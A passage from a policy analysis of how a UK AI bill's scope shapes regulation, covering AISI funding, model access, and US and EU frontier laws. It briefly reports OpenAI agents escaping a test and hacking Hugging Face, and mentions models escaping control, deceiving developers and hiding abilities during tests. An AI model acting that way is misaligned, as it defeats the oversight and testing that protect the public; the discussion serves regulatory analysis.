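In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might mix up two things, so they later also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines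 had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
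| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
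| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, with little sign that they worried less about anything else. The one exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the larger June experiment, where the published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. But only the May experiment included Britons, and the article gives a single result for both countries. The evidence against distraction is therefore weaker for Britons, who made up only about one in seven participants, than for Americans.

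Someone who fears that a wider scope would weaken work on severe risks needs to know whether reading about bias makes people less worried about extinction. The article's regressions do not estimate this. They test the reverse, whether reading about existential risks makes people less worried about immediate harms. The results still count a little against the fear, because if concern were a fixed quantity, more worry about either kind of risk would leave less for the other. But people in the June experiment already thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, and a weaker worry may be easier to displace.

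The larger difficulty is that ministers must divide limited time between risks. A survey participant can worry more about pathogens without worrying less about bias, but a minister who spends an afternoon on chatbots cannot spend it on pathogens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts those findings with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

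It is hard to prove that one agenda has caused the neglect of another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction distracts people by bringing hype and investment into AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that faster development then made more people afraid. It would be just as hard to show that work on bias had slowed work on bioweapon risks. Ministers might do less about both after an election, for example, without either having displaced the other.

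British politicians have paid attention to both severe risks and wider ones. Alex Sobel, for instance, put forward a ban on superintelligence and his committee's plan for a broad bill in the same month. Parliamentary time is a more serious limit than attention. A bill with rules on prisons, recruitment and pathogens would give its opponents many more clauses to fight over, and the rules on pathogens would have to wait for the rest. A government in a hurry therefore has good reason to put severe risks in a separate bill, but this does not justify delaying other bills for years.

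### Money and staff

In 2024 the Commons science committee called the £10 million that the government had announced to help existing regulators deal with AI "clearly insufficient", according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman*. Greg Clark, the committee's outgoing chairman, worried that regulators had so little compared with the companies they were supposed to oversee.

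AISI has received far more. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, pledged £240 million for it in the 2025 spending review, as Out-Law News reported. Her successor, John Healey, added another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists that sum among four investments in AI security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
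- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" of AI-powered defences

These add up to £415 million. Press reports gave larger totals, probably because they counted other things. *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026) put the package at around £600 million, and *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put it at more than £700 million, including support for British technology companies.

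None of the four security investments funds the regulators that handle discrimination or privacy. The closest thing to funding for wider harms in the Treasury's announcement is £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare. That research may be useful, but the money won't pay for inspections of recruitment tools.

The EHRC's budget has stayed at £17.1 million a year since 2012, which its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told MPs and peers was equivalent to a 35% cut (Computer Weekly). That pays for all of the commission's work, most of which has nothing to do with AI. AISI's increase in the latest Budget would fund the whole commission for seven years.

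The imbalance is slightly smaller than this comparison suggests. AISI's funding covers more than one year, and testing frontier models requires a lot of expensive computing. The ICO, which does much of the work on automated decisions, gets most of its income from fees paid by organisations that use personal data. Even so, restoring what the EHRC has lost since 2012 would cost only about £9 million a year. If the government can find £415 million for AI security, it can afford that without taking money from AISI.

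The Commons committee also suggested that the AI industry could pay a levy towards regulation. This money would not come out of AISI's budget, though companies would presumably lobby against the levy.

Competition for staff seems to be the most plausible way in which a wider scope could weaken work on severe risks. Staff are harder to find than money, because AISI recruits engineers who could earn more at the companies whose models they test. A new AI regulator would want some of the same people. The engineers who build tests and run large models could do either job, though a biologist who can judge advice about pathogens is unlikely to leave for a job checking CV software. If 20 of these engineers moved to the new regulator, AISI might struggle to replace them within a year even if the Treasury paid for 40. The damage would depend on how fast the regulator grew and whether it paid more than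 AISI.

AISI already gives other regulators some help. Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its knowledge of models before deployment complements their work (UK Parliament). Sharing what it has learned takes fairly little money and time, but testing every model for fairness would take much more of both. If a company lends AISI a new model for ten working days and AISI spends three of them testing for bias, it has seven left for cyber-attacks, pathogens and loss of control, however large its budget.

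Most tests for bias can wait until a product is on sale. A regulator or university can then send it thousands of invented CVs and compare the results, and the company can usually correct a fault before it has affected everybody. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen should happen before the model is released. AISI therefore has a good reason to keep its limited time with unreleased models for severe risks, even if Parliament wants somebody to test the same models for bias a month later.

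### Cooperation from AI companies

Companies show AISI their unreleased models voluntarily, for both practical and public-spirited reasons. Ritchie points out that they get a useful service for free, because AISI's specialists look for weaknesses that the companies' own staff may have missed. Most frontier developers have also accepted voluntary principles, agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, which include testing models before deployment and being open with governments about the results.

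In 2024, the Commons science committee was already concerned about suggestions that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models (LBC).

The most serious known refusal concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only and with relaxed safeguards. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, cited the Financial Times in reporting that the company had not let AISI test the model beforehand, although similar American organisations had received access. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that people in Britain had begun to fear that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra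 before its release only a week earlier (AJ Bell).

Two weeks later, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave a fuller explanation. It relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, because the administration wanted to secure American systems first. A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless the US government had already tested it.

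On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would keep its access after all. He was "very confident" about the latest models but more careful about the future. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that Narayan said a country reliant on somebody else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

This episode is evidence against the view that a narrow scope protects access. When Anthropic withheld the model, Britain had no AI law and no AI regulator, and ministers had publicly removed bias from AISI's focus 19 months earlier. AISI still lost access because of a decision in Washington about American security. If its remit had included discrimination, the White House would have had the same reason to make its request.

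The case counts almost as strongly against the view that legal powers would solve the problem. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that condition would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to a group of American organisations. In June the US government had gone further by temporarily blocking foreign users from Anthropic's newest models altogether. A British law would work best against a company that wanted British customers but preferred not to be tested.

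Regulation could still make companies less open with AISI. At present a company can tell AISI about a worrying result without much fear of a fine. If AISI could punish the company, its lawyers might advise it to hand over as little as possible. The danger comes mainly from the power to punish, rather than from a wide scope. Companies might be less candid about bioweapons with a regulator that dealt only with bioweapons but could impose large fines than with a research body that studied every harm but could fine nobody. A wider law would still add somewhat to the worry, because companies would have more kinds of findings to fear. For example, AISI might notice that a model marks down women's CVs while testing it for something else.

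Ritchie takes the concern seriously and proposes keeping AISI separate from a new regulator and strictly limiting what AISI can pass on. He notes that companies already trust AISI not to share confidential information with the Competition and Markets Authority or Ofcom, and that financial regulation dealt with a similar problem decades ago.

Separate bodies would probably help, but they would not remove the difficulty. If AISI found that a model gave detailed help with a pathogen, and the developer refused to fix it, few people would want AISI to withhold this from a regulator that could stop the release. But if AISI may break confidence in an emergency, companies will take this into account when they decide what to share. The Tony Blair Institute's idea that AISI should pass its findings to sector regulators has the same drawback. The best compromise is probably to let AISI share general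 lessons about models freely, and confidential details only when the danger is serious.

Voluntary access can also expose developers to legal risk. Ritchie points out that if AISI warns a company about a danger and the company does nothing, someone harmed later could use the warning in a negligence claim. As models become more dangerous, developers could start to see the free service as a liability, even if Parliament passes no new laws.

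Relying on goodwill also gives companies influence over the government. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the new biosecurity laboratory and its partners up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the £165 million the Treasury is putting into the whole biosecurity initiative. The credits cost the companies less than their listed value, and the laboratory may do very good work with them, but the offer gives ministers another reason to hesitate before regulating either company.

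In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised a related worry about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Clifford was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's holding both roles doesn't show that Anthropic has gained anything improper, but a government that depends on good relations with the companies it may need to regulate should be careful about such links.

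### Political support

Ministers also fear that the United States would punish Britain for regulating American companies. Jonathan Reynolds has given the possible loss of American models as a reason not to make testing compulsory. In September, Washington showed that it can quickly reduce Britain's access to American AI, but it acted to protect American systems, not in response to any British law. The episode therefore doesn't show whether British regulation would provoke the same response.

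In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models free of what his administration regarded as ideological bias, and named diversity policies as an example. An administration with that view might accept British tests for bioweapons more readily than a British rule about how an American model should treat race and sex. This is the best political argument for keeping a law on frontier developers narrow, but it would let a foreign government's objections heavily influence which British people the law protects.

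Public opinion in Britain, by contrast, favours more regulation. Ritchie cites a poll from early 2025 in which 78% thought the government should regulate AI technologies, as well as the later polls in which 89% supported an independent regulator and 85% supported stronger laws. Even among the most hopeful group in the poll on stronger laws, who made up 16% of respondents, 79% supported them. He also cites polling in which independent regulators had a net favourability of +26, compared with −24 for AI companies.

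Ritchie doesn't give the full wording of the questions or say how many people answered them, so it is hard to know how much these majorities mean. In his account, the question behind the 85% was about laws to make AI "safe and secure". People could say yes to that whether they had in mind protection from hackers or from an unfair employer. As he describes them, the questions also don't mention any drawbacks. Support might be much lower if pollsters told people that a law could delay the best American models by six months.

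The polls don't show whether people want action on catastrophe, on everyday harms or on both, but the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give some indication. In the last experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but expected the two to have about the same impact if they happened. The participants were Americans recruited online, and the researchers asked them about risks, not laws. If British voters feel the same way, a bill that dealt only with extinction would leave out the dangers they find most believable.

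Public support for stronger AI laws is wide but may not be strong. Ritchie concedes that AI is not yet the main topic when canvassers talk to voters. A voter can favour such laws and still choose a party for its policies on housing or immigration. Ministers can therefore ignore an 85% majority for some time, but they would notice within days if British companies lost access to the best models.

He expects that to change, and predicts that every year until 2029 some AI incident will get more public attention than Mythos did. His examples are a leap in what AI can do with biological weapons, a surge in suicides among users, and a hack of a major public institution. Only the suicides fall clearly outside AISI's present focus. If they came first, people might reasonably ask why the government had spent so much on AI security and still missed them, and AISI could lose support for its other work.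 A government that had dealt with both kinds of harm would be less exposed to that criticism.

Much of the wider agenda would also give the US government little reason to apply pressure. A rule that a British retailer must record how its software treats men and women, for example, would put no duty on a developer in California. A law requiring Anthropic to submit its next model for testing would put AISI's access to models at more risk, even if it covered only bioweapons.

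## How the choice of scope changes the design of regulation

The choice of which harms to cover affects six decisions in drafting an AI bill, some much more than others: what triggers it, whom it binds, what they must do, what counts as evidence, who enforces it and what a harmed person gets. For example, a rule that makes a retailer keep hiring records would apply when the retailer uses software on applicants, while a rule that makes Anthropic submit its next model for testing would apply before anyone outside the company has used the model.

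British drafters can learn from American state laws on frontier AI. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Illinois now has a frontier law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that most American state laws on AI deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, so a law purely about catastrophe is unusual.

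The EU's AI Act of 2024 is much broader and has two sets of rules. One puts duties on companies that build general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The other covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, whatever model they rely on. In the table, training compute means the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
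|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Catastrophes | Catastrophes | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Training compute that triggers the frontier rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Rules for uses such as recruitment | None | None | Yes, but not until December 2027 |
| Can officials stop a dangerous model? | No | No, though large developers must register | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
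| Largest fine for a frontier developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Compensation for victims under the law itself | None | None | None |

### What triggers the law

The two American laws define catastrophe in the same way. The developer must prepare for incidents in which its model could help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of three things:

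- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyber-attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user

With these numbers, a court does not have to decide what "severe" means. But they define only the size of the harm. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and neither law sets a minimum probability. Two developers could disagree in good faith about whether a 1-in-100,000 chance of an epidemic is material.

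The definition does not closely match the idea of a threat to life and limb either. A model that stole $2 billion on its own would count even if nobody was hurt. A gang that used a model step by step to shut down several hospitals would probably not count, even if 60 patients died, because people were supervising the attack. A British bill should not copy this gap, which is strange given how much of the recent evidence of danger concerns hackers who use AI as a tool. The harm must also come from a single incident. If 60 users of one chatbot killed themselves over a year, the total would pass the threshold for deaths but would not count, because they did not die in one incident and the chatbot did none of the three things on the list.

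A law on the wider harms needs a trigger other than a number of deaths, such as the purpose of the system. The EU's high-risk rules use purpose, so they apply to software, large or small, that ranks job applicants, assesses people for benefits or helps the police in certain ways. The Joint Committee on Human Rights (JCHR) distinguishes AI that performs one specific task from generative systems built on a general model, and its proposed law would have to cover both. A purpose-based trigger needs a definition of AI and a list of uses, and people will argue about what each one covers. For example, an employer might say that its software only puts CVs in order and that a person does the recruiting.

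### Compute as a trigger

A compute threshold is practical because a developer can tell in advance whether the law will apply. A threshold based on danger would be circular, because the company would have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing.

Ritchie and colleagues suggest two versions of a British frontier law. The law could cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or any model trained with more than a tenth of the operations used for the largest model at the time. For example, if the largest model had used 5 × 10²⁷ operations, the second version would cover every model above 5 × 10²⁶.

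A moving threshold is better because a fixed one quickly becomes outdated. Ritchie and colleagues calculate that the compute behind the most capable models grew 786 million times between 2010 and May 2024, or about tenfold every 19 months. If growth continued at that rate, a fixed threshold that covered only the best models when Parliament passed it would, within two years, cover models with a tenth of the compute of the leading models at that time.

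The EU already has a threshold that may cover more companies than intended. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety code, a voluntary guide to complying with the strictest duties on general-purpose models, said they had assumed those duties would bind only 5 to 15 companies. But their statement, published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise the threshold, give companies a fast way to contest it and consider thresholds based on what models can do.

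A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Developers keep getting better results from the same amount of training compute, and some models improve when they use more compute on each answer, after training has finished. Small biological tools would fall below the threshold too. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, might one day pose a catastrophic risk and require another law.

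These are good reasons to use compute only to decide who has to run tests, and to base what happens next on the results. Ritchie and colleagues would add other measures, such as the number of users or evidence of specific dangerous abilities. The Tony Blair Institute wanted Parliament to leave thresholds to detailed rules that officials could update. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, so an outdated threshold could stay in force while legislators argued about it.

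Compute is nearly useless as a trigger for regulation aimed at discrimination. A CV-scoring program that could run on an old laptop can treat women as unfairly as a frontier model can.

### Who is bound

SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings, an American research institute. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller companies that train a model above the compute threshold must still publish basic information and report serious incidents, but the clause on fines mentions only the large ones. New York has the same arrangement and exempts academic research at the state's universities.

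The revenue test protects start-ups from paperwork, and the Tony Blair Institute proposed a similar one for Britain. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. A company with rich investors and few customers could train a frontier model and release it for anyone to download.

A broad law has to bind many more organisations. If a retailer's hiring tool runs on an American model, at least three businesses are involved, and each can prevent different mistakes. The EU puts most of the high-risk duties on the company that supplies the hiring tool and lighter ones on the employer. The developer of the underlying model must tell the supplier what the model can and cannot do. This is close to the JCHR's view that responsibility should rest with whoever can best prevent the harm, but it takes much more drafting than a law for eight companies.

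### What developers have to do

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The plan has to explain how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risk, how it uses outside testers and how it stops people stealing the model. When the developer releases a new model, it also has to publish a summary of its risk assessment. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes New York's required plans and reports as identical to California's.

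Neither law sets a minimum level of safety for a model. A developer could find that its model gives useful help with a pathogen, publish a summary of that finding, and still release the model if its own plan allowed it. AEI defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable for a first law, and developers' published promises have some force because the laws forbid false statements and breaches of a developer's own plan. But transparency is weak protection against irreversible harm.

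California and New York define reportable AI incidents narrowly. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will allow 72 hours. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face apparently hurt nobody. Under these rules, OpenAI might have had to report them only if they had also deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A British law that aimed to learn from near misses would need a lower reporting threshold.

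Ritchie and colleagues propose three duties for Britain. Developers would have to:

- avoid imposing intolerable risks on society when they develop or release a model
- protect their models from theft
- give regulators, users and companies that build on their models the information they need

The first duty is much stronger than anything in SB 53 because it concerns the result rather than the paperwork. Its scope would depend almost entirely on one phrase. The law would be narrow if Parliament wrote "intolerable risks to life and national security", but if it wrote "intolerable risks to society", a regulator could use the same clause against a model that systematically marked down disabled applicants.

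If Parliament passed a narrow law, it could let companies meet many of the paperwork requirements with the safety plans they already write for California or Brussels. California may similarly let a developer satisfy its incident-reporting duty by meeting a federal standard that is at least as strict. Accepting existing plans would weaken Jonathan Reynolds's argument that British duties would drive the best models away, although the argument would still apply to any British test that no other country required.

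The American laws may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and members of Congress are working on proposals to preempt it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that a safety group criticised for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted to override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government stop unsafe models. If Congress passed something like the Senate version, a British power to block a model's release would look much less unusual.

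### How the EU ranks severe risks and fundamental rights

The EU's safety code shows how a broad law can still put severe risks first. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four risks that a developer must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks
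- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers

For each of these, the developer has to analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and reduce it if it is not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the developer repeats this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

A second group of risks includes discrimination, privacy, public mental health and sexual images made without consent. The developer must draw on these examples when it looks for other risks, but it has to do more about one of them only if it concludes that the risk is "systemic". Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant effect on the European market and be able to spread widely through the products that use the model.

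Bias will often not meet the first of these conditions. Much weaker models have also ranked job applicants unfairly, so a developer could honestly decide that the problem is not specific to the frontier and take no further action on it under this part of the code. The experts who led the drafting want the Commission to confirm that the strictest duties apply only to risks at the frontier of capability. Such confirmation would make this outcome more likely.

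The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but in practice it excludes most discrimination from the rules for frontier models. The dividing line is closer to AISI's interest in harms that grow with the abilities of the best models than to a simple preference for physical harm, since manipulation is on the compulsory list and need not injure anybody. The EU can defend this because the Act has a second set of rules for recruitment and other sensitive uses, although the defence is weaker while those rules are not yet in force.

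### What the delay to the high-risk rules shows

The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). When the Commission proposed a delay in 2025, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards were not ready. Companies had also complained about the burden.

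The delay is good evidence that a broad law needs a lot of supporting work. A rule that a hiring tool must be accurate and use suitable data means little until someone explains how a supplier can show that its tool complies, and the explanation is different for a medical device. The JCHR's bill would face the same problem because it would also require approval for high-risk systems. Parliament could pass the bill in a year, and job applicants could still wait several more years for it to protect them.

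The delay to the EU AI Act's high-risk rules is weak evidence that broad laws do not work, because nobody has yet tried to enforce those rules. It also does not show that the Act's breadth held up work on severe risks. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the amendment that delayed the high-risk rules left the basic structure of those duties alone. A broad law can bring in its parts at different times, so the slowest part need not delay the most urgent.

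Narrow laws can also be slow to take effect. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the Act will take effect about a year and a half later, after changes that Fisher Phillips says made it narrower and less punitive. That is still faster than the EU's high-risk rules, which will begin more than three years after the AI Act became law.

### Testing before release and measuring in use

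The evidence a regulator needs also depends on the harm. If a model in testing gives a novice correct help even once with a step novices normally fail, that is important evidence about the model, whoever uses it later. Testers need this evidence before release, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model and a terrorist may need to use a model only once.

Failing to find a danger is much less informative than finding one. Suppose a trick for getting round a model's safeguards works once in every 1,000 attempts. If testers make 500 attempts, there is a 61% chance that they will miss it, but a million users would soon find it. Samwald and colleagues therefore require developers to try at least as hard as a likely attacker would, and to guard against models that hide their abilities during a test. They also require developers to keep monitoring a model until they retire it.

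Discrimination is a difference between groups, so no single answer from a model can prove it. It also depends on what the employer does. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 100 and gives women an average of 48 and equally qualified men an average of 50. The scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what happens if 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to two employers that use this model.

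| Score needed for an interview | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women passing for every 100 men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 421 | 84 |
| 70 | 23 | 14 | 61 |

Both employers use the same model, but the stricter one gets a much less equal result. AISI could find the 2-point gap before release by changing the names on invented CVs. But it could not know how many women would lose an interview, because neither it nor the developer knows what score each employer will require. Another employer might ignore the scores or ask the model a different question.

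The Tony Blair Institute also argued that many safety risks depend on how a company builds a model into a product and who uses it, so it wanted even a narrow bill to include monitoring and incident reports after release. For instance, a cyber-attacker may connect a model to tools that its developer never tested.

Checking a model at release can be too late to prevent loss of control, because a developer's own staff may give an unreleased model access to computers and let it work for days. California's SB 53 deals with this by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A British law that applied only when a company offered a model to customers would not cover this danger, however strict its tests were.

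### Who enforces the law

The quickest option is to give AISI legal powers, as Sarah Olney, a Liberal Democrat MP, argued in PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill to be further delayed* (2025). AISI already has the testers, whom a new body would have to spend a year recruiting. But enforcement also needs inspectors, lawyers and a fair way for companies to appeal, and AISI has no experience of these. It would also be awkward for AISI to invent a test, run it and then decide the punishment for failing it, particularly while the science is so uncertain. Companies might also share less information with AISI if it could punish them.

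Ritchie and colleagues prefer a separate frontier regulator that takes advice from AISI. They compare AISI's role with that of the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises government and industry and leaves regulation to other bodies. The regulator could start small because it would supervise few companies. It would still need enough experts to understand AISI's advice and to disagree with a developer's engineers, so it would have to compete for the same scarce staff.

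Ritchie would also let such a regulator decide which businesses get early access to a model that is too dangerous for general release. Anthropic made that decision itself for Mythos, choosing which businesses could use it early to prepare their defences, but Ritchie thinks a regulator answerable to Parliament should have made it. A British regulator could not choose Anthropic's American partners, but it might insist that British hospitals or banks got access at the same time as other customers in Britain. It could do nothing if Anthropic did not offer the model in Britain.

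The JCHR's general regulator would have a far larger job than a frontier regulator. To illustrate with invented figures, a frontier regulator that reviews 30 models a year and spends 200 working days on each needs about 27 reviewers. If a general regulator also has to approve 3,000 hiring, credit and benefits tools a year, at 10 days each, it needs about 136 more. The main advantage of a general regulator is that people who suspect an AI system has treated them badly have one place to complain. An office that passed complaints to the right regulator could provide most of that advantage at much lower cost.

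A broad law can have more than one regulator. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities will do most of the work on high-risk uses. The experts who drafted the safety code wanted the AI Office to have 200 staff for the AI Act, including 100 for AI safety, and recommended following AISI's example in recruitment.

New York is instead setting up an office inside its existing Department of Financial Services. Large frontier developers must register with the office, renew their details every two years and share the cost of running it. The office can also write further rules on safety and transparency. Britain could similarly put a frontier unit inside Ofcom, for example, and charge developers for it. This would be quicker than creating a new organisation, but the unit might get too little attention from a regulator whose main work is broadcasting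 and online safety.

On balance, a separate frontier regulator is the best fit for severe risks, because it would leave AISI free to do research and would have the power to act on the results. It would also suit a wider law, where it could enforce a few duties on bias or children's safety, provided that only developers could meet those duties and the regulator had enough staff.

### What a harmed person gets

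The American frontier laws give victims very little. In California only the attorney general can seek a fine, and New York's Act expressly gives individuals no right to sue under it. Both laws leave existing claims intact, so an injured person could still sue for negligence. The developer's published safety plan might help, since a developer that ignored its own plan would find it harder to claim that it had been careful. California also lets employees sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

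This matters less for a law about catastrophe than for one about discrimination. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed 100,000 people and courts valued each death at £1 million, the bill would be £100 billion, which many developers could not pay, so the law has to prevent the epidemic. Large fines still help with prevention, but the American ones are too small. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

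Anna, the job applicant in the invented case about existing law, needs an individual remedy, because a fine on the developer would not get her an interview. Once the postponed rules apply, the EU's AI Act would entitle her to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in the decision. She could also complain to a national authority, but she would have to seek compensation under other laws. A broad British bill would have the same weakness if it created a powerful regulator but no individual remedies.

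### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in Britain next month, and tests produce the following invented results. AISI finds that the model helps novices correct mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. Given 10,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, the model selects the man's 5,300 times, far too often to be chance. In a four-week trial, 8% of users become distressed when they cannot reach the model, compared with 3% for an older model.

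The narrow law in the table covers only severe risks and gives a frontier regulator the power to stop a release. The broad law is the kind of bill the JCHR wants. The mixed law combines the narrow one with changes to equality law and the Online Safety Act.

| | Narrow law | Broad law | Mixed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | The developer must fix the problem, and the frontier regulator can block release until new tests show that it has | The same, but the general regulator decides | The same as the narrow law |
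| Biased ranking of applicants | No new duty | The developer must try to reduce the bias and warn buyers; hiring tools built on the model need approval | The developer must give buyers the results; large employers must compare how men and women do |
| Emotional dependence | No new duty | The developer must assess and reduce the risk; the regulator can set conditions for companion products | The developer must tell Ofcom, which can require changes to any chatbot that uses the model |
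| Somebody harmed later | Relies on existing law | Can also complain to the AI regulator | Relies on existing law, but can get better evidence |

The response to the pathogen finding is almost the same under all three. A supporter of the narrow focus would therefore lose little from the wording of a broader bill, although the bill might take longer to pass. Adding a power to block the release makes a much bigger difference, because under a British copy of SB 53 the developer could publish its findings and go ahead. A British power to block the release would still not stop a release in the United States.

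The bias result is clear, but it would be a poor reason to stop the release, because most customers might want the model for writing software and some employers would never use it to rank people. The mixed law handles this best because the developer has to pass on what it knows and each employer has to check its own results. The broad law does more to protect applicants from a bad tool in the first place, but it makes every supplier wait for approval, including those whose tools are fair.

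Emotional dependence is the hardest of the three. Requiring a four-week trial before every release would probably be unworkable, because it would delay each new model and developers change their models often. Monitoring after release makes more sense. The broad law could require it from the start, but the mixed law could do so only if Parliament gave Ofcom wider powers. The chatbot powers in the 2026 Act cover illegal content and crime, and it is not illegal for a chatbot to make a user emotionally dependent on it. With wider powers, Ofcom could also deal with small companion apps outside the frontier law.
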